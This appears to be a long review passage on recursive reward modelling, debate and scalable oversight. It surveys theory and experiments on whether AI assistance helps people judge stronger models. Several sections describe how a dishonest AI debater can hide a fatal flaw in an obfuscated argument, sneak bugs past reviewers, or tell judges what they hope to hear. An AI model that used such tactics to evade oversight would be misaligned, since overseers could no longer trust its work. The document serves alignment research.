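In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judging directly by having 15 language models solve problems and then assess solutions from all 15. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about texts. Each judge read a problem and a complete written solution, reasoned about it, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers knew the right answers but didn't show them to the judges.

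The judges usually accepted more than 70% of the correct solutions, but how often they rejected incorrect ones depended heavily on which model had produced them. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weak models contradicting themselves, whereas strong ones might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. This counts against the idea that an explanation restores the judge's advantage, because Qwen2.5-72B had the full reasoning and still accepted most of the stronger model's wrong solutions.

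Judging also depended on solving more than the assumption might suggest. The judges tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution. In 39.1% of the cases where they wrongly rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their own working contained a mistake. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at judging. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for the best solvers. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on right and wrong solutions, so guessing scores 50%. In the other two domains, accuracy on hard problems barely improved with the judge's ability.

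Judging still helped in some cases, such as fairly easy mathematics problems, where filtering answers through GPT-4o narrowed the gap between a small model and a larger one from the same family from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. The models in this study are weak by current standards, so the exact rates are probably out of date. I expect the dependence on the producer's skill to hold up better, since the researchers found it in all three domains and with nearly all the judges.

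Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that judging had a clearer advantage over producing when the task was factual recall. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested whether each model could state the answer and whether it could tell a right answer from a wrong one. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could state it, and recognition survived later training on unrelated facts better than recall did. But after retraining on a new answer to the same question, the models stated the new answer and still accepted the old one.

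Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT 5.4 about the scores of basketball games from 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right and almost none of the open ones. They distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, such as the tour problem, and aesthetic ones, such as recognising great prose. A model may recognise a score that it can't reliably recall, but this is weak evidence of how it would judge an answer that nobody knows yet.

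Whether creative work is easier to judge than to produce has been argued more than measured. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the gap in difficulty should be especially large for creative work, because the writer has to find something both good and new. It also notes that a judge of creative work assesses quality only approximately, so using one to select outputs raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular output is good.

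Whether judging is easier also depends on what the judge has to do. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) contrasts judging a given solution with listing every acceptable one, where models can leave some out without any sign of the omission. Listing everything wrong with a plan may therefore be much harder for an assistant than assessing a single suspected flaw. The paper also cites a result in which language models were better at writing test oracles, which specify what a program should output, than at classifying which oracles were correct.

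### Easier and easy enough

Even when judging a result is easier than producing it, judging may still be too much work for the user. Suppose judging always takes an eightieth of the labour, as in Leike's peer-review figures. A paper that took 1,000 hours to write then takes about 12 hours to judge, and an engineering project that took 100,000 hours takes 1,250. A user with one working week can judge only the paper.

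Assistants are supposed to close this gap. Leike argues that if evaluation is easier than generation, people with AI assistance have an advantage over similarly capable AI systems that produce the work. In the recursion, however, the assistant comes from the level below and may be less capable than the agent whose work it helps to judge. The advantage of judging over producing has to be large enough to make up for that difference, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it can shrink quickly as the producer gets better. The user also has to understand the assistant's report.

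Leike and colleagues assume that judging a result is easier than producing it for *many* tasks, but the recursion requires judging to be easy enough for *every* task in the hierarchy. If each task had a 90% chance of meeting this condition, independently of the others, all the tasks in a hierarchy of 20 would meet it only about 12% of the time. A user who could tell which tasks didn't meet it might avoid them by dividing up the evaluation differently, but the user can't tell when a flaw is well hidden.

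## Which tasks could the recursion reach in principle?

Leike and colleagues use an analogy to formal logic to estimate which tasks recursive reward modelling could reach. The analogy assumes that the agents always find the best move and the user never misjudges, so the estimate is an upper limit.

### A plan and its flaws

To keep things simple, suppose the user's verdict on an outcome is only yes or no, and write F(x) for "outcome x is good". Training an agent with ordinary reward modelling then resembles settling this statement:

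there is an x such that F(x)

The agent supplies x and the user checks F. Logicians call "there is" a *quantifier*, and "for every" is the other common one.

The second quantifier comes in with the assistant. Let x be a plan for moving a hospital, let y be a possible flaw, and let F(x, y) mean that y doesn't sink the plan. A good plan has to survive every possible flaw:

there is an x such that for every y, F(x, y)

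Agent 2 proposes the plan, agent 1 looks for a flaw that sinks it, and the user judges that one pair.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans and 1,000 possible flaws. To find out whether any plan is free of fatal flaws, a user without help might have to check a million pairs, which would take about nine working years at a minute per pair. With two perfect agents, agent 2 proposes a plan, agent 1 names a flaw, and the user checks only that pair. If the flaw is not fatal to the plan, the plan is sound, because agent 1 would have named a fatal flaw if there were one. If the flaw is fatal, none of the 1,000 plans is sound, because agent 2 would have proposed a sound one.

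The user can trust an accepted plan if the critic is perfect, even if the planner is mediocre. A perfect planner matters only for concluding that no sound plan exists.

When the paper came out, a reader on an online forum doubted that the recursion had anything to do with alternating quantifiers. The reader saw no "for every" in an example where one agent splits 1+2+3+4 into 1+2 and 3+4 and someone adds the results. Leike answered that this example describes imitating an expert's reasoning, while recursive reward modelling splits only the evaluation. He described a game in which a planner proposes a plan and a critic points out its largest weakness. The planner wins if the plan passes and the critic wins if it fails, so the alternation comes from their opposed goals. He added that real judgements don't have to be yes or no. Another commenter called the analogy loose because real agents don't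 find the best move at each step.

The analogy covers only the adversarial part of the method. Leike's answer works for assistants that look for weaknesses, but the formula doesn't describe the job of an assistant that summarises a novel, which isn't searching for a y that makes F false.

### More levels, more quantifiers

The user may be unable to judge the flaw either. Suppose the critic claims that the new building's lifts are too small for hospital beds, and the user can't read the drawings. A third agent could point to a larger service lift. The statement is now:

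there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that F(x, y, z)

Agent 3 writes the plan, agent 2 names a flaw in it, and agent 1 answers the flaw. If each has 1,000 options, there are a billion combinations, and the user still judges only one of them. Each further level adds a quantifier to the statement "there is a plan such that every flaw has an answer".

Leike and colleagues observe that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers. They take this as a sign that the method could cover a very general space of tasks. But writing a question in this form is much easier than answering it. If the variables can be any whole numbers, no computer program can settle every such statement, so perfect agents can't exist. The analogy only makes sense if the proposals and replies have a limited length.

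With that limit, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out exactly which problems debate can settle, replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Such an algorithm can handle the class P by answering questions directly, and NP by checking a proposed answer. Each extra round of debate adds a quantifier and, most complexity theorists believe, makes harder problems solvable. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, two perfect debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because a textbook theorem shows how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a chain of alternating quantifiers with an F that is quick to check. The debaters then take turns choosing values for the quantified variables.

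Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She also has to say how many there are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

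For primes below 10^100, the same debate takes about 330 rounds. But an honest Alice would need to know the exact count, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10^50 steps to find it, far beyond any computer. They call the result only an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take from it the idea that a judge's limits need not limit the agents.

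The result also applies less directly to recursive reward modelling than to debate. It requires the number of rounds to grow with the length of the question, whereas Leike pictured a recursion of three to five levels. That corresponds to three to five quantifiers, which probably cover far fewer problems than PSPACE contains. The recursion could perhaps go deeper if one model played many roles in turn.

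### How much depends on perfection

The analogy assumes that the agents play optimally, that training can find such agents, and that the user judges F correctly. Small departures from these assumptions can matter a lot.

Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 hospital plans are sound, and the critic finds a fatal flaw in 90% of the others. It misses the flaws in 99 plans, so 109 plans pass and 91% of those are bad. Training rewards the planner for any plan that passes, so the reward does not favor the 10 sound plans over the 99 bad ones.

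The user's mistakes can be even more damaging. Suppose that for each sound plan, the user would wrongly believe one of the 1,000 possible objections. The user judges 99.9% of the pairs for these plans correctly, but a perfect critic always raises the objection the user would believe, so the user rejects every one of them. Another level of recursion might help if the next agent can show the user why the objection is wrong.

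Irving and colleagues hope that agents can learn near-optimal play by training against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero did in the board game Go. In Go, however, the rules determine the winner without error. Irving and colleagues also mention that training could become unstable if agents learn to be honest, forget how to defend against lies, and then lose to an occasional liar.

### Flaws that no agent can find

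A more specific objection comes from experiments reported in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew that the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments*.

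Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. A standard test can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest agent claims that RSA-2048 is prime and supports this with two subclaims: the number has no prime factor below some number X, and it has none above X. At least one subclaim is false. The honest agent knows this from the test, but an agent that could reliably identify the false one, for narrower and narrower ranges, could factor the number.

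Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different that a judge could learn to distrust the dishonest one. Leike makes a similar point in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. People can understand how the test works and accept its result as evidence, so recursive reward modelling could supervise this task without anyone finding a factor.

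But the same trick works more generally. To defend a false claim F, a debater can choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so one of them must be false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each of these claims in the same way, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, one of them false, and a judge who checks ten at random will miss it 99% of the time.

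Honest arguments can look much the same to the judge, who in both cases sees a long argument, one debater who thinks an error is unlikely, and another who thinks there is one somewhere but can't find it. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had reached around 30 steps with less than half of each written out, and a single error could undermine the whole argument. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable.

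The PSPACE result avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, judges can only trust conclusions in a class called MA, which is NP with a checker that may also make random choices. Roughly, the whole argument has to be short enough for a debater to write out and for someone to check. This removes most of what the extra quantifiers seemed to add.

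Leike complains that the write-up extends the objection to iterated amplification without giving an argument, and that recursive reward modelling is a different method. But an assistant that has to find the flaw in a plan with 1,024 steps faces the same difficulty as the honest debater.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents debate protocols for agents with limited computing power. In these protocols, an honest agent needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. However, the agents have to write out the full argument in a form that people could check. For a large change to a piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

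Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to narrowing the argument down step by step, but give the opponent an easier job. It works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each answer is, and Alice gets a small reward if hers matches a random draw from Bob's estimate.
2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely these are to be true.
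3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. They then split that subclaim in the same way.
4. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check.

In each round, the rules compare Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply. In the last round, they compare his estimate with the person's judgement. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one, so Bob never has to locate a flaw.

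Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. Alice picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and a person checks it. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said that 90% is too high, so on average she gains nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

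Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that needs only moderately more computation and keeps her average reward close to the reward from her correct answers. This holds even if her subclaims are too hard for either agent to settle. The result answers the part of the objection about dishonest agents, because obfuscated arguments no longer increase their average reward.

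The guarantee for honest agents also assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ.

Suppose a conclusion rests on three true subclaims. If it needs all three, it can be misjudged every time even though each subclaim is misjudged only a third of the time, provided exactly one is misjudged each time. That gives ρ = 3. If any two are enough, two have to be misjudged at once, so each has to be misjudged two thirds of the time, and ρ = 1.5. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly like ρ raised to the number of levels. Over ten levels, that is 59,049 for ρ = 3 and about 58 for ρ = 1.5. A conclusion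 drawn from many drug trials can be stable in this sense, but a mathematical proof usually isn't, because one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs with software.

An honest agent whose only argument is long and fragile still loses, so the protocol doesn't solve the other part of the objection, the problem of telling such an argument from an obfuscated one. In their summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge that they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the summary but didn't think it solved the examples in her original post. She had always thought the main difficulty was accepting the honest arguments, since a judge can already stay safe by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated.

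There are other limits too. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten. And the proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs to know the true answers, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find the strategy some other way. (A revision in July 2026 also corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability.)

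The most problematic condition for recursive reward modelling is that Bob must know what Alice knows. In the example with ten subclaims, if Alice secretly knew which one was false, she could pick a true one every time and gain 0.1. Irving wrote in the same discussion that the agents should be the same model or similar ones, and that the argument fails if Alice is much stronger than Bob. But in the basic version of the recursion, the assistant may well be the weaker agent. The variant in which one model plays every role fits the theory better.

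Work on the theory continued in 2026 with *Debate is efficient with your time* and *How to Avoid Debate*. The second paper turns to interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a more powerful prover.

### Knowledge that the agent can't explain

An agent may also know something true but have no argument for it. For example, a hypothetical system might design a drug but be unable to say why the drug works. Leike took this example from research on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting AI systems to report what they know when people can't check it. A second system of the same ability doesn't help the user much, because it might also predict that the drug will work but can't explain why either.

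Barnes and Christiano think this kind of knowledge is common among people. Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer, but they can much less often write down an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Their confidence may come from concepts that took years to learn, or from having seen many similar problems. In a later comment, Barnes mentions a model that has learned to translate without translated examples. It might get a sentence's meaning right but be able to offer little proof.

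The formula with x and y doesn't account for such knowledge. It assumes that the agents can always reduce the question to something the user can judge, and adding levels doesn't help if the user can't make that final judgement. Prover-estimator debate has the same limitation because it also ends with a claim for a person to judge.

### Rejecting the work, or aiming lower

Leike's first reply is to discard work that comes without evidence. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he gives the example of a program that relies on some number being prime, when the agent has only an intuition that it is. The assistant points out the missing evidence, and the user discards the program, whether the intuition is correct or the agent is trying to sneak in a bug. People might then have to run much slower code or do the task themselves.

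This reply is convincing when the evidence is visibly missing. An obfuscated argument appears to have plenty of evidence, and each of its 1,024 claims may look reasonable. To be safe, the user would have to reject every argument that is too long to check and would fail if it contained a single mistake, including the honest ones. Prover-estimator debate does much the same thing automatically.

Rejection can therefore protect the user from both problems, but it makes the method less useful, and nobody knows by how much. Leike doubts that the loss is large, partly because experiments had found no clear example of a model spotting a flaw without stating it. The loss matters more in a competitive market, because a company that accepts unexplained drug designs may get ahead of one that rejects them, at least until a slow-developing side effect appears.

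His second reply is that recursive reward modelling only has to work for alignment research, because AI systems could then help find a better method. An AI system that does alignment research could be fairly narrow and wouldn't need training on long-term outcomes in the real world. It also wouldn't compete directly with less careful systems, so its users could discard more of its work.

This makes the target much smaller, and some of the work within it is easy to check. Leike gives the example of a system that proves theorems, where a simple program can verify each proof. Conceptual work is much harder to check, and in the same essay he says that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece represents real progress. He argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because nobody could convince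 others that a solution worked, which may be true but doesn't make the research any easier to evaluate.

The most important result would be a claim that a new training method is safe. This is a "for every y" claim, because the method has to survive every possible flaw, and missing one could be disastrous. Leike asks for especially intense scrutiny of this research because it would shape the next generation of AI systems and could give a misaligned system a way to gain power. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Irving adds that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If the judges all share that optimism, an agent can learn to tell them what they hope to hear.

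## Does an AI assistant help people judge better?

Every level of recursive reward modelling above the first depends on the user judging better with an assistant than without one. Researchers have tested single levels of assistance since 2022, mostly with assistants that write *critiques*, which are statements of what is wrong with an answer.

### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI ran an early test, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected over 6,000 summaries of more than 2,000 texts, with each summary covering one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. People also wrote critiques of summaries, and the researchers trained language models to imitate both the summaries and the critiques. In one example, a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom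 was in a video game.

The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some also saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any with a click. This group found about 50% more flaws than those without critiques and took only slightly longer. When the model had written the summary, people found a flaw in 54% of cases without help and in 78% with help.

Someone who sees eight complaints might simply accept bad ones. To check this, the researchers had some writers hide a flaw in their summaries and record what it was. Other people found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid, and 71% of the assisted ones. The assistance therefore led to many more valid critiques, and also more invalid ones, without making the average critique noticeably worse. Even with help, people missed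 more than half of the hidden flaws, in a task that took them about ten minutes at most.

This tested only the assistance part of recursive reward modelling, because nobody trained the summary-writing agent on the assisted judgements. Saunders and colleagues named that as a possible next step, followed by assistants that help train other assistants. They had first tried to help people compare answers, the kind of judgement reward models usually learn from, but found this harder to work with and switched to listing flaws.

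### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

An assistant can only warn the user about a flaw if it can put the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: writing an answer (*generation*), telling whether an answer is flawed (*discrimination*), and explaining the flaw (*critique*). To measure all three on one scale, they looked at the quality of the answers that each ability leads to:

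- For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer.
- For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and they took the one it rated as less likely to be flawed.
- For critique, the model wrote two answers and criticised both. A person judged whether each criticism was valid and how severe it was, and the researchers took the answer that came out better.

Suppose single answers average 5.0 on a seven-point scale, answers chosen using the model's own ratings (discrimination) average 5.4, and answers chosen using its critiques average 5.2. The critiques would give the user half the improvement that the ratings could.

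Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. Their discrimination also improved, staying ahead of critique by about the same margin at every model size. Among the artificial tasks, discrimination was ahead on logic puzzles, while critique was ahead on addition and reading-comprehension tests. Overall, there was no clear trend of critique catching up.

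Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques. Such an assistant would let through flaws it could have detected. But a model can also suspect an answer without having noticed a specific flaw, for example because it recognises the style of a writer whose summaries are often bad. This would fit Leike's remark later in 2022 that experiments had found no clear example of a model spotting a flaw without stating it. The measurements come from models that learned only by imitation, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current systems.

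### Non-experts, a model and an answer key

Researchers need to know the right answers to test whether help improves judgement, but the method is meant for tasks where nobody knows them. They can get around this by hiding a known flaw, or by choosing a task that experts can judge and giving it to non-experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed the second design in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the experts take no part until the end, when they check how well the non-experts did. This puts the non-experts in a similar position to future users whose AI systems know more than any expert.

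*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version run at Anthropic, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with a language model they knew to be unreliable. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question.

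On the exam questions, participants scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% with the best prompting method, and together they scored 75%. On the stories, participants scored 49% alone, the model scored 67%, and together they scored 77%. Published estimates for experts are about 90% on the exam questions and about 94% on the stories.

The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people per task. The researchers had removed a fifth person from each group who did too well alone to count as a non-expert. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which would not happen in real use. They also became too confident. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

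Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that participants did worse on exam questions when they had more than one exchange with the model. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But the researchers suggest that part of the gain came from participants using a simple strategy of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

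A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose each participant either knows the answer or guesses among four options. A score of 57.2% then means knowing 42.9% of the answers and guessing a quarter of the rest. With the simplest prompt, the model also scored 57.2%. If participants accept its answer whenever they would have guessed, and it does equally well on those questions, they score

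0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 = 0.756

or 75.6%. The participants actually scored 75.4%. This doesn't prove that they used the strategy, and it is probably generous to assume that the model does equally well on questions that people find hard. But it does show that a team can beat both of its members without anyone evaluating an argument. The strategy stops working once the user knows nothing that the model doesn't, which is the situation recursive reward modelling is supposed to handle.

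The results on the stories are harder to explain this way. Participants there reported asking the model for quotations and looking them up in the text, so they checked its claims at least some of the time.

### Planted bugs and real ones

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code, which takes more expertise to judge. They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained the critic on these rankings by ordinary reward modelling, which is the first step of the recursion.

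The planted bugs made the critiques easier to judge because the contractors knew what a good critique should mention. On unmodified code, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated tests.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience in Python programming and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, CriticGPT made trivial complaints and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one.

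The researchers then let contractors start from the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. With this help, the contractors wrote more complete critiques than people did alone. Their critiques were no more complete than the critic's own but contained fewer invented bugs, so the contractors mostly contributed by removing false claims. This matters for training because an invented bug would lower the score of good code.

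CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the critic had picked out the suspicious cases. There was also no answer key, so some people may have believed a false critique.

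McAleese and colleagues did not train a code-writing agent on the assisted judgements, because training with and without the critic would have been expensive. They assume that catching more bugs would lead to better code, but acknowledge that it might not, because critics can introduce new biases while removing some human ones, and a reward model would learn any consistent bias. The study also used only short code, with no multi-file programs, so it resembles the work of a 2024 chatbot more than that of current coding agents.

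### A strong critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) comes closer to measuring the training signal itself, although its judges are language models. A model proposes a solution to a problem and argues for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution with no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and a program could check every solution.

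The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are correct.

Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings. With Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as proposer and critic and Opus 4.5 as judge, the score on the puzzles rose by 15.7 points. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it rose by 14 points. A pair of Qwen models gained 14 points on programming, but only 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge. The other two pairings, both on programming, showed no significant gain.

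Where the critic helped, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points. This error is especially harmful in training, because it rewards flawed work.

According to the study, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks its claims. In the pairings that gained nothing, neither condition held. The critics were about as good as the judges, and the judges mostly stopped checking once a critic was involved. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It treated the critic's disagreement as something to summarise rather than check. Because the two conditions failed together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

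All five of the stronger models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but two of them still gave criticism that didn't help. In this study the critic was as capable as the proposer, but in the basic version of the recursion the critic may be weaker.

One critique produced almost all of the gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the verdicts. This is encouraging for simple assistance, where one assistant comments and the user decides. The researchers didn't train an agent on the labels, and they note that better labels don't guarantee a better agent.

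### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

People can also stop checking what the AI tells them. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two experiments, using questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. But the model's initial answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of them. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the others when the model was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned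 this second comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and did about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and an explanation from GPT-4, whose answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Average accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. The suggestions may just have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

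People were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in a group that received $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a wrong legal answer may cite a real statute but misapply it. A user who looks up the statute and finds that it exists may then trust the whole answer more.

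Ten more people did the research without seeing an AI answer, and they averaged 73% too. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answers held anyone back. The researchers also trained a later model, GPT-4o, on 72 records of how top performers did their research, hoping it would judge answers better. The trained model did no better than the untrained GPT-4o did when asked directly.

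### Showing evidence without a verdict

How much people defer to an AI assistant depends on what it shows them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People recruited online judged whether sentences from the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web correctly judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

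People did better than the fact-checker on the sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers therefore accepted its verdict when its confidence was high and gave the other 280 sentences to people. They then varied how much of the fact-checker's work people could see: its search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence.

Only the version that showed just the search results and the quotations significantly improved overall accuracy on these sentences. It raised accuracy by 8 percentage points where the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the reasoning and the verdict, they did even better where the verdict was right but much worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing a case for each side made no difference, and Jain and colleagues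 suspect that people may have ignored it.

The full procedure, in which several people judged each uncertain sentence, was 91.3% accurate when they saw the evidence and 89.3% accurate when they had no help, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more accurate through practice, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence, made them less accurate than showing them nothing.

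An assistant that gives people evidence to check without stating its conclusion therefore seems safer, at least for fact-checking, where a quotation can settle the question. It is less clear what would serve the same purpose for a long plan or a novel.

Showing users an assistant's conclusion need not do serious harm if they can check it quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a test with people reviewing default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. The assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate, and reviewers using it outperformed the assistant alone. They sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes. The study recommends such assistants for tasks where checking an answer is faster than finding one.

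Help can also make judges agree without making them right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four reviewers rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI critique of it. The paper's original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four reviewers are too few to prove much, and nobody knows the correct rating. But if a shared critique pulls ratings together, a developer could mistake the agreement for reliability, and any error in the critique would affect all the ratings in the same way.

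### When people add something

Three of the studies with human judges report accuracy for people alone, the AI alone and both together:

| Study and task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories with a time limit | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues, discussion with the AI | 55% | 75% | 71% |
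| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 73% (ten people) | 75% | 73–74% |
| Jain and colleagues, uncertain sentences, evidence only | 69% | 60% | 73% |

The human-AI teams did better than either member alone when the people had something to contribute. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants knew some of the exam answers and could look up quotations in the stories. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, participants were already better than the AI at judging the sentences they received. Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants knew little about, and their teams did no better than the AI alone. They also cite a review of 106 earlier experiments, in which teams did worse on average than the better of their two members. In that review, teams tended to gain when people were better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

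This is a problem for recursive reward modelling, which is meant for tasks where the agent is better than the user. On such tasks, the user can improve on the assistant's verdict only by checking claims they couldn't have come up with themselves, such as a specific bug, a quotation or an input that makes a program fail. If the user can't check the claims, their verdict depends on how much they trust the assistant. The reward model then mostly learns the assistant's opinion, and the human judgement adds little information despite its cost.

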